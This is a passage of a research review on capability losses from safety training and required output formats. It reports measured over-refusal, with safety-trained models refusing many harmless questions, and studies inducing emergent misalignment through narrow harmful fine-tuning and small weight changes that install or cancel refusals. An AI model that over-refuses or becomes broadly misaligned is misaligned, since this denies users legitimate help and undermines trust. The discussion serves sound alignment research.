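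Larger models kept overrides less well than smaller ones, which suggests that scarce capacity isn't what makes overrides hard to keep. The small size of the weight change seems to be a better explanation. If a few hundred thousand numbers are enough to install a refusal, a similarly small change could cancel it. Reversal also depends on the later training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that reversion comes disproportionately from examples with large gradients, where the training answer differs greatly from what the aligned model would write.

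### Narrow and general changes

A behaviour that applies everywhere might need a smaller weight change than a conditional one, because the network doesn't have to learn when to use it. Evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on other subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it with rank-1 additions to nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. A broad change in behaviour can therefore need as small a weight change as the refusal training did.

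*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues later argued that this broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If the same is true of other overrides, making a model treat Rome as the French capital in only one story may take a larger weight change than making it do so everywhere. Misalignment is an awkward test case, though, because pretraining text contains plenty of bad advice. Harmful answers may therefore override the helpful manner learned in post-training more than the pretrained prior.

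Li and colleagues also found limits to the broad change. They trained six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and scored the models' answers to 822 varied prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal states, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Putting the same content in a different format, such as writing medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. An override can therefore stay partly limited to prompts that resemble its training data, even without training meant to limit it.

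The general change also takes more than one form. Li and colleagues extracted the direction that separated misaligned from ordinary answers in the internal states. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on medical advice made that version more misaligned.

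Differences in the length of training answers can easily distort comparisons of how long such changes last. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), these differences explained most of why a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. After evening out the lengths without changing the meaning, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

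## Capability losses measured before and after alignment training

Alignment training adjusts a model to be helpful, truthful and safe. Developers can measure its side effects by giving the model the same tests before and after. The *alignment tax* is the difference:

alignment tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

The difference between a model's capability scores before and after alignment training is a total, so it doesn't show what caused a loss. A model might score lower because training damaged its knowledge, because its new style of answering interferes with the task, or because it now refuses some harmless questions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as this difference and lists interference between weight changes, data selection, training settings, badly calibrated refusals and the choice of benchmark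 as possible causes.

Ordinary benchmarks rarely call for a refusal, so the alignment tax from refusal training should reflect damage done during training. Changes of style are harder to classify. A model that has learned a new style uses it in every answer, so A_off can't be measured, and the alignment tax combines training damage with any loss caused by using the style at inference time.

### Early measurements

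Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for alignment taxes in Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their simplest method was to leave the weights unchanged and put a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with an AI assistant, before each task. The prompt typically lowered small models' scores on language and programming tests but made little difference to large models' scores.

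Because the weights stayed the same, the small models' loss arose at inference time. The loss fits the prediction that overriding pretrained defaults hurts small models most, but Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt simply confused them. Testing a prompt of the same length with no assistant in it would have helped separate the two explanations.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early losses. The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, but training lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation.

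The researchers repaired most of this damage by pairing each update that raised the reward with one that raised the probability of text from the pretraining data. People liked the answers just as much. A network of the same size could therefore hold both the new behaviour and most of the abilities it had been losing, which suggests the losses came from forgetting rather than a lack of capacity.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models lose abilities. The best remedy in the study was merging models after training, which usually means averaging their weights.

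### The safety tax on reasoning models

The losses are much larger in some experiments with reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three 32-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to reason at length. That training had made the models better at hard problems but more likely to answer harmful requests. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

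The study compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, a harmful request is followed by a short fixed thought and a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before giving a safe answer. The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
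|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its reasoning accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and made the model only moderately safer. Some of these differences are less reliable than they look. For example, the 10-point drop on AIME 2024 after SafeChain amounts to three of 30 problems.

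It is also unclear how far the safety training went against a *pretrained* default. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to only 17% of the requests before reasoning training raised the figure to 60%. Much of the tendency that the safety training had to override therefore came from the reasoning training.

The results for the other two models are stronger evidence about the cause. After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B fell from 49.5% to 41.4% on GPQA, while its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5. Since the model became no safer, safer behaviour can't explain this loss of accuracy. A distilled DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only 1 point on GPQA, though its harmful score also fell only modestly, from 50.7 to 42.1. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training text does less damage when it resembles what the model would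 write itself.

### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) by having each model rewrite the reasoning and answer from each example of its safety data in its own words. They kept the original wherever the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of following them. The new examples mostly teach the same refusals but should contain fewer of the confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues linked to forgetting.

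Xie and colleagues tried three datasets on s1.1-7B and one on s1.1-32B. The scores are averages over four reasoning and knowledge tests, one of which differed between the two models.

| Model and safety data | Before | After original data | After rewritten data | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
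| 7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |

The models stayed nearly as safe when trained on the rewritten data. With DirectRefusal, the 7B model's average safety score was 99.5% after the original data and 96.3% after the rewritten data, and with R1-ACT it was 98.4% after both. Refusing harmful requests therefore didn't require most of the capability loss from these two datasets. Some of the remaining loss may also be unnecessary, since better data might reduce it further.

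However, rewriting changes more than how familiar the text is. DirectRefusal repeats the same thought in every example, and a model that rewrites it many times will probably produce thoughts that vary in content and length. STAR-1 already contained longer, more deliberate reasoning, and rewriting it avoided only a fifth of the loss. Variety or length could explain this pattern just as well as familiarity.

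Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning accuracy fell as the models drifted further from the original. They measured drift by comparing each model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's answers. But a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers whatever the reason, so drift and accuracy would be correlated even if unfamiliar training text played no part in the loss. A better test would measure, before training, how improbable each training example is under the original model.

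Ten examples were enough to raise the 7B model's average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. This agrees with the rank-1 experiments and suggests that much of the usual training adds little safety while continuing to reduce capability. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 57% to 16% as the number of unrewritten examples increased from 100 to 600.

One result suggests that alignment training can avoid any loss of reasoning ability. When Xie and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on rewritten data, the 7B model reached a safety score of 98.7% and a reasoning score of 59.2%, slightly above the original model's. But the matching run on unrewritten data ended with exactly the original model's scores on three safety tests, so that training apparently had no effect. Without a working comparison, we can't tell how much of the result came from the rewriting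 and how much from the adapter.

### Keeping updates away from general abilities

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the direction of each training step. To a first approximation, a step that reduces the error on safety examples changes the error on a general task by

change in general error ≈ −η × (g_safe · g_general)

where η is the learning rate and the two g's are the gradients of the two errors. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative and the general error rises. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prevent this by removing from the safety gradient whatever lies along the general one. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general gradient points along the second axis, training uses (3, 0).

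They estimated two general directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, using 100 to 200 examples for each. They re-estimated the directions regularly because they change as the weights do. They tested the method on two models that went through supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two given answers. The table compares the method with other remedies. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and the safety column gives scores on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

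| Training | Qwen 7B: IFEval | Qwen 7B: safety | Llama 8B: IFEval | Llama 8B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3 | 44.8 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary | 51.9 | 95.5 | 43.3 | 99.9 |
| Averaged weights | 60.4 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 83.3 |
| General data mixed in | 56.9 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| LoRA | 29.4 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection | 64.0 | 97.1 | 57.7 | 94.5 |

Projection avoided 97% of the loss on IFEval for Qwen and 60% for Llama. Averaging the weights and mixing in general data also restored ability but lost much of the safety, so part of the recovery may come from overriding the pretrained defaults less. Projection also lost some safety in Llama, which scored 45.8 on a second safety test, WildChat, compared with 59.4 after ordinary training.

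LoRA did far more damage here than training all the weights did, unlike in the rank-1 experiments. The difference may come from the data, the training method or the settings.

Two further comparisons suggest that the direction of the update matters. Qwen originally scored 3.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 1.6% after ordinary DPO. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected only the helpfulness direction during DPO, it scored 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they protected the truthfulness direction instead. When they estimated both directions once and never updated them, it scored 1.5%, no better than with ordinary DPO. That run also removed directions from every update, so the benefit depends on which directions are removed. These scores are all very low, though, and a model trained to be cautious might answer fewer factual questions without having forgotten the answers.

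Projection also protects only the capabilities that the chosen examples represent. Qwen scored 73.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before safety training, 72.1 after ordinary safety training and 70.6 after safety training with projection.

### Rewarding safe answers

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does, so it might also reduce the safety tax. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek reasoning models to check whether a request is harmful while they reason. The model earns separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with its reasoning, and being useful. The researchers call these rewards verifiable, although another language model, GPT-4o, assigns them. Only the rewards for mathematics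 and programming come from checking the result directly.

General ability barely changed. The average score on tests of mathematics, programming and academic knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4 in the 1.5B-parameter model, from 65.5 to 64.8 in the 7B model and from 73.4 to 73.8 in the 14B model. The 7B model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. In the 671B-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. For example, the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

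The method also trains on mathematics and programming problems and projects gradients, so these results don't show what the rewards achieve alone. Its projection is gentler than the one above because it changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. Removing the projection lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by about 2 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 1. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the same scores by about 2 and 4 points.

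The same experiments include a simpler form of reinforcement learning, GRPO with a single reward for safe answers, which lowered general ability by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points at the three smaller model sizes. These losses leave little for the more complex method to recover, and they confirm that strong safety training need not reduce ability as much as DirectRefusal does.

### Changing the prior itself

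If overriding a pretrained default reduces a model's capabilities, developers could avoid the loss by pretraining the model to have a different default. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in similar situations.

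The model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the extra documents and 9% of the time with them. On questions from sources not used for the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22% respectively.

The effect survived later training. After both models received the same fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the altered prior chose it 9% of the time. Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding 500 million tokens of such documents at the end of pretraining, a tenth or less of the amount used in the full version, produced most of the benefit.

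General ability fell slightly. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% over seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the model trained on the documents throughout and 47% for two models trained on them only late. The model trained on them throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions, while the two late models scored 83% there but lost 6 points on MMLU. Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance. They also point out that other researchers had tuned the original mix of training text for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

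These models learned the aligned behaviour as part of their default, so they did not have to override it, but they still lost 2 to 4 points. A loss of that size after ordinary alignment training is therefore weak evidence that overriding a default reduces capability.

The experiment shows that developers can shape a prior with little loss of capability, but it barely tests how much capability is lost by training against one, so a better prior might still reduce that loss. The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it had no strong misaligned default for post-training to override. The later safety training also focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on the deception and power-seeking that the documents covered.

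### What else lowers the scores

Some of the largest reported losses can't be explained by lost knowledge alone. After training on R1-ACT, Xie and colleagues' 7B model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options and random guessing would score about 10%. Many of its answers must have been missing, unreadable or refusals, or there must have been some other systematic problem. Before this training, the model scored 28.7%, about half the score of the Qwen model without reasoning training, so some of these problems may predate the safety training.

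Refusals could explain some of the loss, as they could for Xue and Mirzasoleiman's fully fine-tuned model. Xie and colleagues found that their trained models relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the original 7B model refused none of the harmless questions, while the version trained on DirectRefusal refused half. But refusals probably don't explain all of the loss. The model trained on R1-ACT refused only 19% of these questions, compared with 51% for the one trained on STAR-1, yet it lost twice as much reasoning accuracy. General benchmarks can also miss refusals altogether. Before Sun, Liu and colleagues added training on harmless requests, their method made a model refuse 48% of the harmless prompts in three refusal tests, up from 5% originally. With that training, it still refused 22%.

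Training examples with one short thought may teach a model to think briefly about everything, which would lower its scores on hard problems without damaging its knowledge. A limit on answer length can instead penalize long thinking. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, so a model that thought for too long got no credit. They also cite a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

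Measurements of the safety tax vary so much that a single figure means little. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The model's MATH500 score fell from 91.6% to 48.8% in Huang and colleagues' experiment and from 92.6% to 74.4% in Xie and colleagues'. After training on STAR-1, the 7B model in Xie and colleagues' experiments lost 17 points, but a DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 4 in the experiments by Sun, Liu and colleagues, who used different tests.

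Results across model sizes are also inconclusive. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both models, DirectRefusal lowered the 7B model's scores by an average of 47 points and the 32B model's by 26, as expected if limited capacity causes the loss. But when Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on safety data, IFEval scores fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with no clear trend.

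None of these studies isolates conflict with the pretrained prior. Rewriting the data comes closest, because it keeps the refusals and makes their wording more probable, but it also alters length and variety. It also tests only conflict over wording, and the decision to refuse may conflict with the model's defaults as much as before. The models released with *Alignment Pretraining* would allow a cleaner experiment, because they include versions that differ only in what their pretraining data contained about AI. One of these was trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly. Researchers could train these versions on the same examples of an aligned behaviour until all of them show it equally often. If conflict with the prior reduces general ability, the version that started furthest from the behaviour should lose the most.

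## Reasoning losses under required output formats

Unlike alignment training, a request for a particular output format leaves the model's weights alone, so any loss of accuracy is an inference-time cost.

People ask for fixed formats mainly so that other software can read the answers. JSON, a very common one, puts named fields and their values inside braces. XML marks each field with tags, and YAML uses line breaks and indentation. A model normally works through a mathematics problem in prose, so writing the solution as JSON overrides a default of style, though one that comes from post-training as well as pretraining. The *format tax* is the accuracy that this costs:

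format tax = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy with the required format

### The first claim and the reply

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that models performed much worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a required format. They tested small, cheap models of the time and averaged over nine versions of each prompt. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One type of JSON prompt let the model choose its own fields, and the other required one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

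| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, set fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Some of these losses come from syntax errors. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's answers with set fields could not be parsed as JSON. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors and still lost 27 points.

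The order of the fields also affected accuracy. Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on joining the last letters of several words. With OpenAI's JSON mode, which is meant to guarantee valid JSON, the model put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not help it reach the answer. Its accuracy was 2%, compared with 57% in free text.

Required formats often helped on classification tasks. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 42% of the time in free text, 60% in JSON and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the formats helped by limiting the model to the permitted answers.

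Will Kurt of .txt, which sells software for structured output, replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*. He objected that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use a tool but mentioned neither JSON nor the fields it should fill in. He also criticised the use of a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a looser pattern, so the measured loss depends partly on how leniently testers read the free text.

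Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran Llama 3 8B on the three reasoning tasks. Structured output now scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on a task where the model tracks objects as people swap them.

However, Kurt's comparison doesn't measure the full loss from required formats. As Castillo (2024) points out in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Kurt's "unstructured" prompts for the first two tasks also asked for JSON, so the two conditions differed only in whether software enforced the format. Castillo gave the unstructured version a plain-text layout and confirmed that Llama 3 8B did almost as well with structured output. GPT-4o-mini also did about equally well in both conditions on the first two tasks, but on the object-tracking task structured output lowered its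 score from 95% to 90%, and from 93% to 66% when the prompt included three worked examples. Better prompts therefore removed most of the loss that Tam and colleagues had reported for Llama 3 8B, but not every loss in other models.

### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Software can enforce a format through *constrained decoding*. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest:

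new probability of a valid token = original probability ÷ total probability of all valid tokens

Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the required format, can distort an answer because it checks only one token ahead. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B, both valid, but only 1% of what it would write after A fits the format, while everything after B does. Constrained decoding begins with A half the time. Sampling whole answers and keeping only the valid ones would yield answers that begin with A about 1% of the time (0.005 ÷ 0.505). Constrained decoding can therefore force a model into continuations it would rarely write.

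Much research has tried to correct this distortion. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested whether the distortion causes most of the loss. They gave ten models competition mathematics (MATH-500), science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and asked for responses in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with a reasoning section before the answer. They counted right answers even when the format was broken. The table shows changes from free-form accuracy, averaged over tasks and formats.

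| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format in prompt only | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
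| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. To separate the two causes in these models, Lee and colleagues used the same full prompt, which described the format and gave examples, with and without constrained decoding. The prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6, so better decoding methods could recover only a minor part of the loss.

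The losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Across the open models, accuracy fell significantly in 72 of 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method, and rose significantly in 4. If formats had no effect, a 5% significance level would produce about seven significant results, split roughly evenly between gains and losses. Most of the significant losses were in mathematics and logic.

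Scoring errors could inflate the measured loss, as Kurt had warned. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues first scored answers with a program that missed many correct ones because of the markup around them. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the average loss on that test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Within the Qwen and OLMo families, the larger model lost somewhat less reasoning performance, as expected if limited capacity causes the losses. But SmolLM3 3B, the smallest model, lost less than Qwen3 32B, partly because its free-form GPQA score was already below chance and could not fall much further.

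The results are also weakly consistent with the idea that a format does more harm the further it is from a model's default. Chat models often use Markdown headings without being asked, and Markdown lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for JSON. However, the models followed the Markdown template less than half the time when nothing enforced it, so they may have lost less accuracy because they ignored the request more often.

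Three of the four closed models had no average loss without constrained decoding. Their developers may have trained them on structured output, which would have made these formats less of a departure from their defaults, but Lee and colleagues could not check this. Familiarity with one format may not carry over to others. With constrained decoding, GPT-5.4-nano gained 2 points on MATH-500 in JSON but lost 59 in XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Constrained decoding had a small average effect in the open models, but this doesn't apply to every model.

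Formats also changed how models approached problems, sometimes for the better. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form answers with a table that it filled in too early, whereas JSON made it reason in order. A format tax is therefore a net figure that can include gains from a better approach as well as losses.

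### Longer templates and cut-off answers

Fan (2026) soon challenged the claim that newer closed models lose nothing, arguing in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format does harm when a task already takes most of a model's "capacity". Fan gave four closed models 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset and asked for a much longer JSON template, in which the model had to restate the problem, classify it, list known values and possible pitfalls, check every step and describe an alternative method.

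Such a prompt asks a model for extra content as well as JSON. Fan therefore added a *prose control*, a prompt that asked for nearly the same content in ordinary text. The difference between free-form and prose accuracy estimates the effect of the extra content, and the difference between prose and JSON accuracy estimates the effect of the format.

| Model | Free-form reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
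|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36.2 points in total, 28.2 of them only with JSON, but most of the loss came from a 2,048-token limit that cut off 49% of its JSON answers. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, which was 4.7 points below free-form reasoning and higher than the 80.7% for detailed prose in the original comparison. Fan reports the longer limits only for JSON, so the original limit may have hurt the prose answers too. Still, there is little sign that JSON itself harmed Haiku's reasoning.

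By contrast, none of GPT-4o-mini's answers reached the limit, and allowing 8,192 tokens raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. It typically wrote 752 tokens in free form and 852 with the long template. Since the JSON answers also had to include restatements, classifications and checks, the model probably wrote less of the derivation, even though it had room for more.

This explains why Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in one paper and nothing in the other. Lee and colleagues used a template with two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan used a long template and allowed 2,048. His own tests of shorter templates agree with Lee and colleagues:

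| Model | Free-form | Two fields | Approach, steps and answer | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

A two-field JSON template did no measurable harm to any of the three models. The extra fields caused the losses, but GPT-4o-mini lost far less when it gave the same content in prose. This comparison may not completely isolate the effect of syntax, because the JSON prompt also banned any text outside the fields and split each step into a description, an expression and a result, while the prose prompt let the model write a continuous derivation.

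Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, also found little effect from short templates. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with JSON, XML and YAML, each with a reasoning field and an answer field, and report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance levels. At the 5% level, two comparisons showed an effect, when about one would be expected by chance. One was a loss of 2.7 points and the other a gain of 3.7.

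These results don't rule out moderate effects. GPT-4o scored above 94% on mathematics and object tracking even without a required format, so only a large loss would have shown up on those tasks. On a test about computer operations, its accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but even this 8-point difference was not statistically significant. The method can also miss real losses on hard problems.

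### What "capacity" means here

Fan says that formatting uses up a model's capacity, but he doesn't observe that capacity directly. He estimates it from each model's accuracy on other hard tests, and finds that models with higher scores lose less accuracy when they have to answer in JSON. Accuracy on the task itself doesn't predict how well a model will cope with the format, because Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both solved about 89% of the problems in free form.

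Some of this pattern would appear even without competition for a resource. If a format reduces the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5, accuracy falls from 95% to 92% in a strong model, but from 60% to 48% in a weaker one. Fan's main regression accounts for this by using log-odds, and the difference between stronger and weaker models is still significant. But the regression covers only four models, and training on structured output could explain the difference equally well.

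Fan also shows that Sonnet reasons much more briefly than Haiku. On problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. Part of what Fan calls spare capacity may therefore be spare output length, which is consistent with the effect of the token limit on Haiku.

The evidence about the strongest models is weaker. When Fan repeated the long-template test on Sonnet, its accuracy was 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. He attributes the difference to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Still, the claim that JSON doesn't reduce Sonnet's accuracy depends on which run one trusts. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but this difference of seven problems was not statistically significant. The paper needs replication because it has a single author and most of its samples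 contain 100 problems.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If formatting interferes with written reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before formatting its answer, which is called *delayed formatting*. Tam and colleagues tried an early version in which the model answered in prose and then converted its answer to the required format. Accuracy was nearly the same as in free text.

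Lee and colleagues tested two ways of delaying formatting on their six open models. In the two-turn method, the first prompt doesn't mention the format, and the model converts its answer in response to a second prompt. In the thinking method, the prompt includes the format from the start, but the model first reasons in a hidden scratchpad where the format doesn't apply. In mathematics, formats lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points when neither method was used. With two turns, accuracy was at most about 1 point below that of free-form answers. With thinking, it was at most 3 points below that of free-form answers also written after thinking.

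The two-turn method can do more than remove interference, because the second turn gives the model another chance to answer. When OLMo 3 7B used its scratchpad, its free-form accuracy on GPQA was 32%, compared with 43% without it, possibly because long reasoning hit the token limit. A second turn raised the scratchpad score by 15 points on average. A gain that large can't come from undoing a format tax, since the free-form answers had no required format.

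Fan asked models to reason first, then add the JSON at the end of the same answer. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But this JSON had only three main fields, so the template was also much shorter. It closely resembled Fan's medium-length template. Haiku scored 86% with the medium template without delayed formatting, as well as it did with delayed formatting. GPT-4o-mini scored 47% with the medium template and 57% with delayed formatting. Fan ran the two experiments separately, and scores shifted by several points between runs, but the shorter template appears to explain all of Haiku's recovery and about half of GPT-4o-mini's.

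Required formats may interfere with reasoning by changing how much a model writes in its answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens shorter. Models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format made the text much shorter or much longer, and least likely when the length hardly changed. This is a correlation, and the models sampled their answers at random, so some correct answers would have changed anyway. The hidden reasoning was about as long with a format as without one, and few sentences in it mentioned the format.

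Fan's most restrictive conditions left the models almost no room to reason. GPT-4o scored 17% when he asked for a JSON object containing only the answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when he forced it to submit its answer as a function call, a structured request to another program. When the function call was optional, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote ordinary text and scored 57%. These losses fit the theoretical results on written reasoning, since a model that can't write out its reasoning has far fewer serial steps.

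Some effects of format do not depend on written reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX in writing tasks lowered the judged quality of the text, even after they removed the markup. Having the model think beforehand did not solve this, perhaps because it still had to compose the text in the required format. In *Lost in Formatting* (2026), Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro fine-tuned models to extract information from documents and found that changing only the output format could shift a standard accuracy score by more than 40%.

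On reasoning tasks, delayed formatting shows that the model still has the necessary ability, and that the loss arises when reasoning and formatting share the same text. This is evidence that the two compete for serial steps across tokens, but it doesn't show whether formatting also uses up layers. Postponing the format would help in that case too, because no forward pass during the reasoning would have to track brackets and quotation marks. The two-field template is a better test of whether formatting uses up layers, since the model must track the JSON while writing the whole derivation inside one field. Fan's models lost nothing with this template, while most of Lee and colleagues' open models lost several points and also tended to write less.

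## Added instructions, including ones the model already satisfied

A request for JSON makes a model depart from its usual prose and also gives it another condition to keep track of. If only the departure lowers accuracy, adding a condition that the model's answer already met should do no harm.

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that each of 21 models answered correctly. They turned features of each answer into five requirements, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then asked the question again with these requirements attached and counted how often the model was still right. In a manual check, 195 of 200 requirements fitted the answer they came from.

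The table gives the percentage of solved questions that some of the models still solved. Multi-hop questions require a model to combine several facts.

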